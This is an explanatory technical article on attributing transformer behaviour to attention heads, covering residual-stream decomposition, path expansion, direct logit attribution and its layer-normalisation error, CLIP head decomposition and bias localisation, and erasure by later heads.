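# Attributing behaviour to attention heads with residual-stream decomposition, spectral analysis and embedding interventions

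## What attention heads do and what it means to attribute behaviour to them

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which components called attention heads move information from one place in a text to another. Even Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Every head adds its output to the same running set of vectors, so one cannot tell from the model's prediction alone which heads produced it. Attributing a behaviour to a head means establishing how much the head contributes to the prediction and which features of the text it depends on. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow.

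Residual-stream decomposition, spectral analysis of a head's weights, and embedding interventions all use the same algebraic description of the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this description on models with at most two layers.

### From tokens to scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. It outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The *embedding* turns each input token into a vector of $d$ numbers, one column of a matrix $W_E$. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a second vector that encodes the token's position.

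This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. Each layer then changes the stream twice, both times by addition. The attention layer adds the outputs of its heads, and the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") adds an output of its own:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Nothing overwrites the stream. A later component can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

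An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. No single matrix can describe an MLP layer because of the nonlinear function, so the algebra below covers only heads.

Before each of these components reads the stream, *layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies learned weights and a learned offset. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Every step except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which researchers fold into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the whole vector, so researchers usually record the divisor on a given input and treat it as a constant.

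After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the first token is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

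### One head: where it reads and what it writes

A head at position $i$ computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which shrinks the vector to a smaller size (often 64 or 128 numbers). It averages these small vectors with weights $A_{ij}$, the *attention pattern*, which are positive and sum to one. It multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ to return to the full size. Since all three steps are linear once the weights $A_{ij}$ are known, they collapse into one expression:

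$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the *OV matrix*. If a head attends from the last token of a sentence with weight 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", its output at that token is $0.9\,W_{OV}x_{\text{Mary}} + 0.1\,W_{OV}x_{\text{John}}$.

The attention pattern comes from two further matrices. The head forms a query $W_Q x_i$ at the reading position and a key $W_K x_j$ at each candidate position, and their dot product is the attention score:

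$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

Most implementations divide the scores by the square root of the head's size and then apply softmax across positions. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the *QK matrix*, and the score is a bilinear form in it: linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed, and linear in $x_j$ when $x_i$ does. (Authors who write vectors as rows, such as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, define the OV matrix as $W_V W_O$ and the QK matrix as $W_Q W_K^{\top}$.)

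So one matrix determines where a head reads and another determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors in their one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV matrix's output does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

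Because the QK and OV matrices are separate, attention patterns are also easy to over-interpret. The attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant information to move still attends somewhere, often to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small and the head writes almost nothing. Attention on a token is therefore evidence about the QK matrix, but inferring the effect on the output also requires the OV matrix.

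### Why the outputs of heads add up

Textbook descriptions of the attention layer look different. They stack the averaged value vectors $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same computation. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and the rules of matrix multiplication give

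$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

For example, if two heads have the single numbers 2 and 3 as their averaged values, with output columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the stacked product is $(5,3)$. The separate outputs are $(2,0)$ and $(3,3)$, which also add to $(5,3)$. Stacking is faster to compute, but adding is better for analysis because it gives each head an exact share of what its layer wrote.

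Some recent models keep several vectors per position instead of one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the update is $X_{\text{new}} = BX + C\,F(AX)$. The rows of $X$ are parallel streams, $A$ blends them into one input for the attention or MLP layer $F$, $C$ distributes the output over the streams, and $B$ mixes the streams with each other. Every layer has its own $A$, $B$ and $C$. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to these models.

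The sum over heads is still valid if one records the mixing matrices on a given input and holds them fixed, but each head's term is then multiplied by the product of the $B$ matrices of all later layers. The effect of this mixing depends on depth. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams and 43 layers. Removing the mixing from layers 22–42 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, while removing it from layers 0–21 raised it by 41%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *GHC* that several other large models use a variant with no mixing. In those models, each stream is again a plain sum.

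### Composition: heads that use the output of other heads

Although heads' outputs add, a later head can still depend on earlier ones because it reads a stream that already contains their outputs. It can use them in three places. In *Q-composition*, the earlier output enters the later head's query and changes which keys the query matches. In *K-composition*, it enters the keys and changes which positions match a given query. In *V-composition*, it enters the values and changes what the head moves. With attention patterns fixed, a V-composed pair acts like one extra head whose OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$, the product of the later head's OV matrix and the earlier head's.

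The standard example is the *induction head*, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each word as one token. An induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises its logit. The head cannot do this alone because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the streams at "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" initially have no information in common, so nothing marks "Lovelace" as the place to look.

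A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer supplies the link. At every position it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token forward, so the stream at "Lovelace" now also carries a trace of "Ada". Write $e_j$ for the embedding at position $j$ and assume that the previous-token head attends only to position $j-1$. The stream at $j$ is then $e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}e_{j-1}$, and the induction head's score, counting only the plain embedding on the query side, splits into two terms:

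$$s_{ij} = e_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_j + e_i^{\top}W_{QK}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_{j-1}$$

The second term is K-composition. If the matrix in its middle gives high scores to matching tokens, the term is large exactly when the token before position $j$ equals the current token. Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer model and showed that it works even on repeated strings of random tokens. They later corrected an error in their measure of composition. The link to the previous-token head remained, and the corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

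In larger models, researchers usually identify induction heads by behaviour. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) require two properties on repeated random text: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (*prefix matching*), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). Few heads score highly on prefix matching. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3 out of 1, and a few reach 0.98. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes induction heads that copy whole words rather than individual tokens and also take part in word-level translation.

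### A standard task: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on attribution comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject, and his two mentions are labelled S1 and S2. Both names are available to copy from the context, so the model has to favour the one that appears only once.

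*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this with a circuit of 26 heads. Its main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and IO had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The probability of IO averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to", but those words don't affect the logit difference. A head that raises both names' logits equally doesn't affect it either, although such a head may be the reason the model predicts a name at all.

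### Direct and total effect

The previous-token head shows that a head's contribution can be measured in more than one way. It writes its output at "Lovelace", several positions before the prediction, so it adds nothing to the vector that the unembedding reads, but the induction head cannot find its target without it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these two senses of contribution with definitions from causal inference. The *total effect* of changing a component is the change in the output when everything computed after it changes in response. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. Only a component at the final position can have a direct effect on the next-token logits.

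Suppose three heads affect the logit difference at the final position of an IOI prompt. Head A adds 3 and head C adds 1. Head B is in a later layer than A and uses A's output in its query. It adds 2 when A is active and nothing when A is inactive.

| | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| A at zero, B and C unchanged | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A at zero, B free to react | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

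Removing A has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −5. The remaining −2 is the *indirect effect*, which passes through B. Suppose instead that B is a backup that adds nothing while A is active and 2 when A is removed. The intact logit difference is then 4, and removing A lowers it only to 3. A's direct effect is still −3, but its total effect is only −1. Someone who knew only the total effect would rate A as minor, though it contributes three quarters of the intact model's logit difference.

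Researchers measure total effects by *ablation*, which replaces a component's output and reruns the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which can mislead because later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes that average, and the result depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, so that the average kept the grammar of the sentence but removed the information that a name repeats. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one other input.

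Resample ablation is one direction of a more general method, *activation patching*, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that copying from an altered prompt into the original tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If a behaviour needs two heads together, restoring only one won't bring it back, and if either head is enough, removing only one won't disrupt it. In both directions, the result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. For example, swapping "John" for "Alice" throughout a sentence locates components that carry the identity of names, but misses any that detect only that a name is repeated.

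### What each tool measures

Residual-stream decomposition isolates what a head added to the residual stream on a particular input, which is the head's term in the sum at the final position. Direct logit attribution, one form of this method, multiplies that term by the unembedding to get a number, such as the 3 for A in the table. The number measures only the head's direct effect on the logits, so a previous-token head, which acts through later heads, scores zero.

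Spectral analysis uses the eigenvalues or singular vectors of a head's OV and QK matrices to find what the head would do with any given residual-stream contents, without running the model on an input. The copying score, for example, indicates whether an OV matrix tends to raise the logit of the token the head attends to. This effect depends on the head attending to that token, and a head whose weights would copy any name may rarely attend to one.

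In an embedding intervention, researchers change the model's input vectors but not its weights, then measure the effect on attention patterns and predictions. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, combined this method with residual-stream decomposition and spectral analysis to study small models trained only on indirect object identification (IOI). Adhikari gave every name the same averaged embedding, so the model could no longer tell names apart. If a head's attention pattern does not change after this intervention, the head is locating names by their position in the sentence.

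## Splitting the residual stream into one contribution per head

Every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so the stream after the last layer is a sum with one term per component. Take a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. Write $e_n$ for the embedding at the final position $n$ (plus the position vector, if the model has one), $h^{l,k}_n$ for the output of head $k$ in layer $l$ at that position, and $m^l_n$ for the output of that layer's MLP. Substituting each layer's update into the next gives

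$$x_n^{\text{final}} = e_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{H} h^{l,k}_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l_n$$

Leaving layer normalisation and biases aside for the moment, the logit of a token $t$ is the dot product of this vector with $u_t$, the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $t$. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t\cdot e_n + \sum_{l,k} u_t\cdot h^{l,k}_n + \sum_{l} u_t\cdot m^l_n$$

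Each term is a single number, the component's direct logit attribution for token $t$. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 terms for heads, 32 for MLP layers and one for the embedding. These 1,057 numbers add up to the logit, and computing them all takes only one forward pass.

An MLP term can be split further into a sum of one term per neuron, each equal to the neuron's activation times its fixed output vector. Ferrando and colleagues therefore assign each neuron its own attribution in the same way.

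### Splitting a head's term by source position

A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so its attribution splits into one number per position:

$$u_t\cdot h^{l,k}_n = \sum_{j\le n} A_{nj}\; u_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j^{l-1}$$

Here $x_j^{l-1}$ is the stream at position $j as the head reads it. The head from the earlier example attends to "Mary" with weight 0.9 and to "John" with weight 0.1. If the OV matrix turns the vector at "Mary" into +5 for the logit of "Mary", and the vector at "John" into −1 for the same logit, the two positions contribute 4.5 and −0.1, and the head contributes 4.4 in total. On a prompt of 20 tokens, the 1,024 heads yield 20,480 contributions, one per head and position.

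This split is more informative than the attention pattern alone because it gives a number near zero to a position with a large attention weight but a tiny value vector. However, it identifies the position the head read from, which may not be where the information originated. For example, a previous-token head may have written information about "Ada" into the stream at "Lovelace" before a later head reads from that position.

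### Path expansion: separating chains of heads

To trace information back through earlier heads, Elhage and colleagues hold all attention patterns fixed at the values from an actual run. Every head then becomes a linear function of the stream vectors. In a two-layer model without MLPs, let $H_1$ and $H_2$ stand for the combined action of the heads in each layer. The first layer produces $x^1 = x^0 + H_1x^0$, the second produces $x^2 = x^1 + H_2x^1$, and multiplying out gives

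$$x^2 = x^0 + H_1x^0 + H_2x^0 + H_2H_1x^0$$

The term $x^0$ is the *direct path* from embedding to unembedding. It carries no information between positions, so it can only express which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The two middle terms are paths through a single head. The last term contains the paths through pairs of heads. These are the V-composed pairs from the previous section, which Elhage and colleagues call *virtual attention heads*. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths.

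Direct logit attribution merges some of these paths. It attributes to a second-layer head everything that passes through it, whether the content came straight from the embedding or through a first-layer head. If a second-layer head adds 3 to a logit and 2 of that came through a first-layer head, path expansion assigns 1 to the second-layer head alone and 2 to the pair.

The price is the number of terms. Each additional layer multiplies the number of paths by $1+H$, so 32 layers of 32 heads would have $33^{32}$, or about $4\times10^{48}$, even without MLPs. With MLPs the expansion stops at each nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues therefore measure whole groups of paths at once, sorted by how many heads they pass through:

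1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Record the loss, a measure of prediction error.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved in the run before. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, once for each further order of path.

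In step 2, every head reads only the embeddings, so the saved outputs contain only single-head paths and the recorded loss reflects only the direct path. Step 3 adds those saved outputs to the stream, so its loss includes the direct path and all single-head paths. The second-layer heads then read a stream that contains first-layer outputs, so the outputs saved in this step also contain two-head paths, which enter the stream in the next run. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of paths with one more head.

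In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the two-head paths had only a small marginal effect. Among the single-head terms, the second-layer heads mattered most. The layers still interact through the saved attention patterns, which come from the intact model, so each induction head attends where the previous-token head led it to attend. The procedure removes only V-composition and leaves Q- and K-composition in place. It also adds short paths before long ones, so if a single head and a pair have the same effect, it attributes that effect to the single head. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

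### Choosing the direction

Direct logit attribution measures a component's output along one direction in the residual stream, and so far that direction has been the unembedding vector of a single token. This can mislead, because a head that adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" may also add 3 to every other token's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The logit difference removes this problem. Its direction is $u_a - u_b$ for a correct token $a$ and a wrong token $b$, and a positive value means the component raises the logit of $a$ relative to that of $b$. The sum $u_a + u_b$ reveals heads that promote both tokens equally, which contribute zero to the difference. Together the sum and the difference contain the same information as the two logits, since $\text{logit}_a$ is half of their total.

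For example, let the stream have two dimensions, with $u_{\text{Mary}} = (1,1)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (1,-1)$. The sum direction is $(2,0)$ and the difference direction is $(0,2)$, so the first coordinate promotes both names and the second separates them. Three heads write the following vectors:

| Head | Output | "Mary" | "John" | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2.5, 1.5) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
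| Y | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.5, 2.5) | 2 | −3 | −1 | 5 |

X contributes most in the direction for the logit of "Mary", Y in the direction for the sum and Z in the direction for the difference. Ranking the heads by the logit of "Mary" alone would put Z last, although Z adds more to the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" than the other two heads combined. The two heads of Adhikari's small IOI model also split between sum and difference, with one mainly adding to the logits of both names and the other contrasting them.

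Adding a constant to every token's logit raises the sum, just as it raises a single logit. Subtracting twice the average logit over the vocabulary corrects for this. The choice of wrong token also matters. Comparing "Mary" with "John" isolates the choice between names, while comparing "Mary" with "the" also picks up heads that make the model expect a name. *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), annotated source code from the interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that this choice is "both important and difficult" and recommends also checking a component's effect on all tokens.

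The direction can also come from a concept. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) represent a concept as a vector, such as the average residual stream on prompts that involve the concept minus the average on prompts that do not. They then rank heads by the cosine similarity between this vector and each head's output, averaged over a set of prompts. In an image classifier, the concept is a class, and the vector is that class's row of the unembedding matrix.

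Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so a head that writes a tiny vector in exactly the right direction outranks a head that writes a large, partly aligned one. Cosine similarities also don't add up to the model's output, as dot products do. They are better suited to finding candidate heads than to measuring how much each one contributes.

### Layer normalisation and the frozen scale

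The final stream passes through layer normalisation before it reaches the unembedding. With learned weights $\gamma$, a learned offset $\beta$, the stream's mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, the logit is

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t\cdot\left(\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta\right) + b_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $b_t$ is the unembedding's bias for token $t$, if it has one. To fold the fixed linear steps into the unembedding, define $\tilde u_t$ as $\gamma\odot u_t$ with the mean of its entries subtracted. Then

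$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{\tilde u_t\cdot x}{\sigma} + u_t\cdot\beta + b_t$$

and a component that wrote the vector $c$ gets the attribution $\tilde u_t\cdot c/\sigma$. The divisor $\sigma$ comes from the actual run and is the same for every component. TransformerLens uses the recorded value for this reason: normalising each component by its own standard deviation would give each a different divisor, and the parts would no longer add up to the whole.

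This is an exact division of the logit that the model produced. An attribution only approximates the change that removing the component would cause, because removal also changes $\sigma$. Suppose $\tilde u_t\cdot x = 80$ and $\sigma = 10$, so the logit is 8 apart from constants. If a head supplies 20 of the 80, its attribution is 2. If the stream without this head has a standard deviation of 8, the logit after removal is $60/8 = 7.5$. The head's true direct effect is 0.5, a quarter of its attribution, because the smaller divisor enlarges the other components' contributions.

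In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attribution for the correct next token with its true direct effect, which they computed by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

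That figure applies to single logits. The gap equals the rest of the logit, $\tilde u_t\cdot(x-c)$, times the change in $1/\sigma$, so it grows with the other components' contributions, including any part that all tokens share. The shared part cancels in a logit difference, so the gap there may be quite different.

Baroni and colleagues also built versions of GPT-2 in which the error is zero, by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant. This is more drastic than freezing the scale for attribution, which uses the true value on each input. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had found that switching every layer to a constant at once damages the model beyond repair, but that the model recovers if the layers are switched one by one with brief training in between. Baroni and colleagues used this gradual approach to remove the division from all four sizes of GPT-2,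 and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes another method, which gradually removes all the normalisation layers together, with losses in a similar range. One variant keeps the final normalisation, so direct attribution remains approximate.

Models without the division are useful for checking an attribution, but they behave differently from the originals. Baroni and colleagues found them overconfident, and traced part of this to a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer. These neurons write large vectors that affect all logits almost equally, so their attribution to any logit difference is close to zero. In the original GPT-2 medium, they still influence the prediction by increasing $\sigma$, which shrinks all the differences between logits. An attribution that freezes the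 scale misses this influence completely. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss of the original model changed, but the loss of the version without the division did not.

The other normalisation layers matter for path expansion, because a path through several heads includes the divisor of each layer at which a head reads the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes it hard to compare paths that run through different sets of layers.

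### Assigning the biases

Many models add constant vectors, called biases, that belong to no particular head. An attention layer has one output bias shared by all its heads. TransformerLens leaves this bias out of the heads' terms and collects such constants from all layers in a separate row. An MLP layer's bias stays in that layer's term unless the layer is split into neurons, in which case the bias moves to the separate row.

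A head may also have a bias $b_V$ on its value vectors. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, wherever the head attends. Counting it as part of the head rather than as a constant changes the head's attribution by the same amount on every prompt, so comparisons between prompts are unaffected. The offset $u_t\cdot\beta$ and the unembedding bias $b_t$ likewise depend only on the token. Llama and several other recent models leave out most biases, so this choice matters little for them.

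### The logit lens

A related method, the *logit lens*, applies the unembedding to the whole stream after each layer instead of to one component's output. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. TransformerLens includes an example with a small eight-layer model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Of the 50,257 tokens, 4,442 score higher than " road" at the start, 408 after four layers, 78 after six, 387 after seven and 6 at the end.

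The count rises between the sixth and seventh layers, so progress towards the answer isn't steady. Most of the final improvement comes from the last layer. The lens can't be used to attribute that improvement to a head, because each reading mixes everything written so far. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues treat the separate contributions as more fundamental.

If every reading of the lens used the same divisor, the difference between two successive readings would equal the attribution of the layer between them. TransformerLens instead recomputes the divisor for each reading, because an early stream can be much smaller than the final one. The difference between readings therefore reflects both what the layer wrote and the change in divisor.

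### The same decomposition in image models

Vision transformers also build their output by addition. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It classifies an image by encoding a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picking the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector.

The image encoder cuts the picture into patches, which play the role of tokens, and adds one extra position, the class token. Its output is the final stream $z$ at the class token, multiplied by a matrix $P$ that projects it into the space shared with text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the attention layers' part of this output into one vector for each layer $l$, head $h$ and source position $i$:

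$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,A_i^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

The ViT-L-14 encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads and processes 256 patches plus the class token, so the decomposition gives 98,688 vectors, one per head per position. Summing over positions gives each head's contribution, and summing over heads gives each patch's contribution. Because the vectors lie in the space shared by images and text, any sentence can be encoded and used as a direction, whereas a language model's unembedding has directions only for the tokens in its vocabulary.

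To find which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced groups of them with their averages over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They replaced terms only in the final sum, so the inputs to later layers did not change. Replacing all MLP terms lowered the accuracy of ViT-L-14 from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the terms from every attention layer except the last four also had little effect, but replacing those from the last four reduced accuracy drastically. These results measure only direct effects, and the late heads still depend on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

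They then labelled the heads of the last four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan, which takes a head's outputs on many images and a large pool of descriptions. It projects the outputs onto each description's vector and selects the description along which they vary most across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. The selected descriptions were places for head 11 of layer 21, including the Arizona desert and Seoul, numbers for head 10 of layer 23, and mostly colours for head 11 of layer 22.

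Gandelsman and colleagues used these labels to improve accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. After they removed the heads associated with the background, accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures rose from 48% to 73%.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, asked how few heads a classification task needs. They kept the top 5% of heads, about 19 of 384, and set every other term in the output sum to zero. The table shows the average accuracy of OpenCLIP-L, a CLIP model, over ten datasets.

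| Terms in the output sum | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All heads and MLP layers | 0.70 |
| All heads, no MLP layers | 0.62 |
| Best 5% of heads, chosen with labelled images | 0.73 |
| Random 5% of heads | 0.33 |
| Heads with a trained weight for each | 0.84 |

The small set's advantage over the full model comes mostly from two datasets of digits. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.85 on handwritten digits and from 0.41 to 0.53 on photographed house numbers. On most of the other datasets, it fell by a few hundredths. A general-purpose model's output contains contributions irrelevant to recognising digits, and removing them helps more on digits than on everyday photographs.

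Basile and colleagues also examined the *principal components* of each head's outputs, the directions along which the outputs vary most. In the late layers, the first component explains only about 10% of the variance on average. For some heads this component closely matches the TextSpan labels, but for others the labels depend on several components, so a one-word name such as "colours" can leave out much of a head's output.

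Basile and colleagues' method, ResiDual, trains one weight for every principal component of every head and MLP layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It raised OpenCLIP-L's average accuracy to 0.92 with about 43,000 trained weights, while training a full linear map on the output reached 0.91 with 590,000. They expect ResiDual to fail when none of the directions that the heads and MLP layers already use carries the relevant information, because it can only strengthen or weaken those directions.

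In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition to look for the source of a known gender bias. When ViT-L-14 assigned 25,416 photographs of people to 42 professions, it labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of male doctors. To find the heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over the pictures of a profession and compared the result with text vectors for the profession and for gender. Four heads in the last three layers met their criteria.

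Replacing the outputs of these four heads with their averages lowered Cramér's V, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly gender and predicted profession are associated, from 0.381 to 0.362. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.30% to 64.72%. In ten trials with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, V averaged 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads, because Yasser and colleagues set their selection thresholds by searching 2,400 combinations for the lowest V and did no such search for the random heads.

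Among doctors, head 4 of layer 23 accounted for 87% of the reduction in V, and averaging its output raised the share of female doctors the model recognised from 13.4% to 26.3%. Averaging all four heads lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points. The heads carry a signal the model uses for both professions, and removing it shifts errors from doctors to nurses.

The same procedure found three candidate heads for age, but averaging them changed V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among security guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young and 44.8% of the old, the association with age became slightly stronger. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the text vectors for age may be poor directions for finding it.

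## How later layers cancel, replace or rescale a head's contribution

A head's direct logit attribution is its exact share of the final sum, but it may be much larger or smaller than the head's full effect on the prediction. A later layer may cancel what the head wrote. If researchers remove the head, other components may compensate, and the final layer normalisation may enlarge what remains. A head can also write in directions that the unembedding hardly reads, so its attribution is close to zero even if later layers depend on it.

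### Erasure

A head's output stays in the residual stream until another component subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues noted that a transformer's heads and neurons together have far more dimensions than the stream they share, and speculated that some components free up space by deleting earlier content.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads and a stream of 512 dimensions. They call the process *erasure*. One component writes a vector, other components use it, and a later component reads it and writes its negative. To follow a vector $b$ through the model, they use the *projection ratio*

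$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which measures the proportion of $b$ present in $a$. Suppose a head writes $b=(2,0)$ and the stream is then $(2,3)$. The ratio is $4/4=1$. If a later head writes $(-1.8,\,0.5)$, the stream becomes $(0.2,\,3.5)$ and the ratio falls to 0.1. The later head's own ratio is −0.9, so it removed 90% of $b$. Along the unembedding direction $(1.5,\,0)$, the first head still has an attribution of 3. The later head has −2.7, and together they add only 0.3.

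In GELU-4L, the vector that disappears is the output of L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from 0). On 300 samples of training text, this output stayed almost fully present through layer 1, but the median ratio was only 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads counteracted L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it.

Two components could write opposite vectors because both respond to something earlier, rather than because one erases the other. To test for erasure, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream only where the six heads compute their values, which blocks V-composition. The six heads' ratios then went close to zero, and the ratio in the stream after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output.

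To see how this distorts attribution, they took the model's top two predictions at every position of 30 text samples and measured how much L0H2 and the erasing heads contributed to the logit difference between them. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that comes from reading L0H2. This part's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with L0H2's, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

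Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts whose correct answers have unembedding vectors that line up with L0H2's output. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and L0H2 has a large attribution in favour of "bottom". They replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the attribution hardly changed. The same happened on the other three prompts, where the answers were "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code. When they did the same to the other heads with the highest attributions, those attributions changed greatly.

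L0H2 therefore favours "bottom" regardless of the text, and its attribution isn't evidence that it computed the answer. Janiak and colleagues chose these prompts to expose the problem and studied one head of one small model, so their result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in this way.

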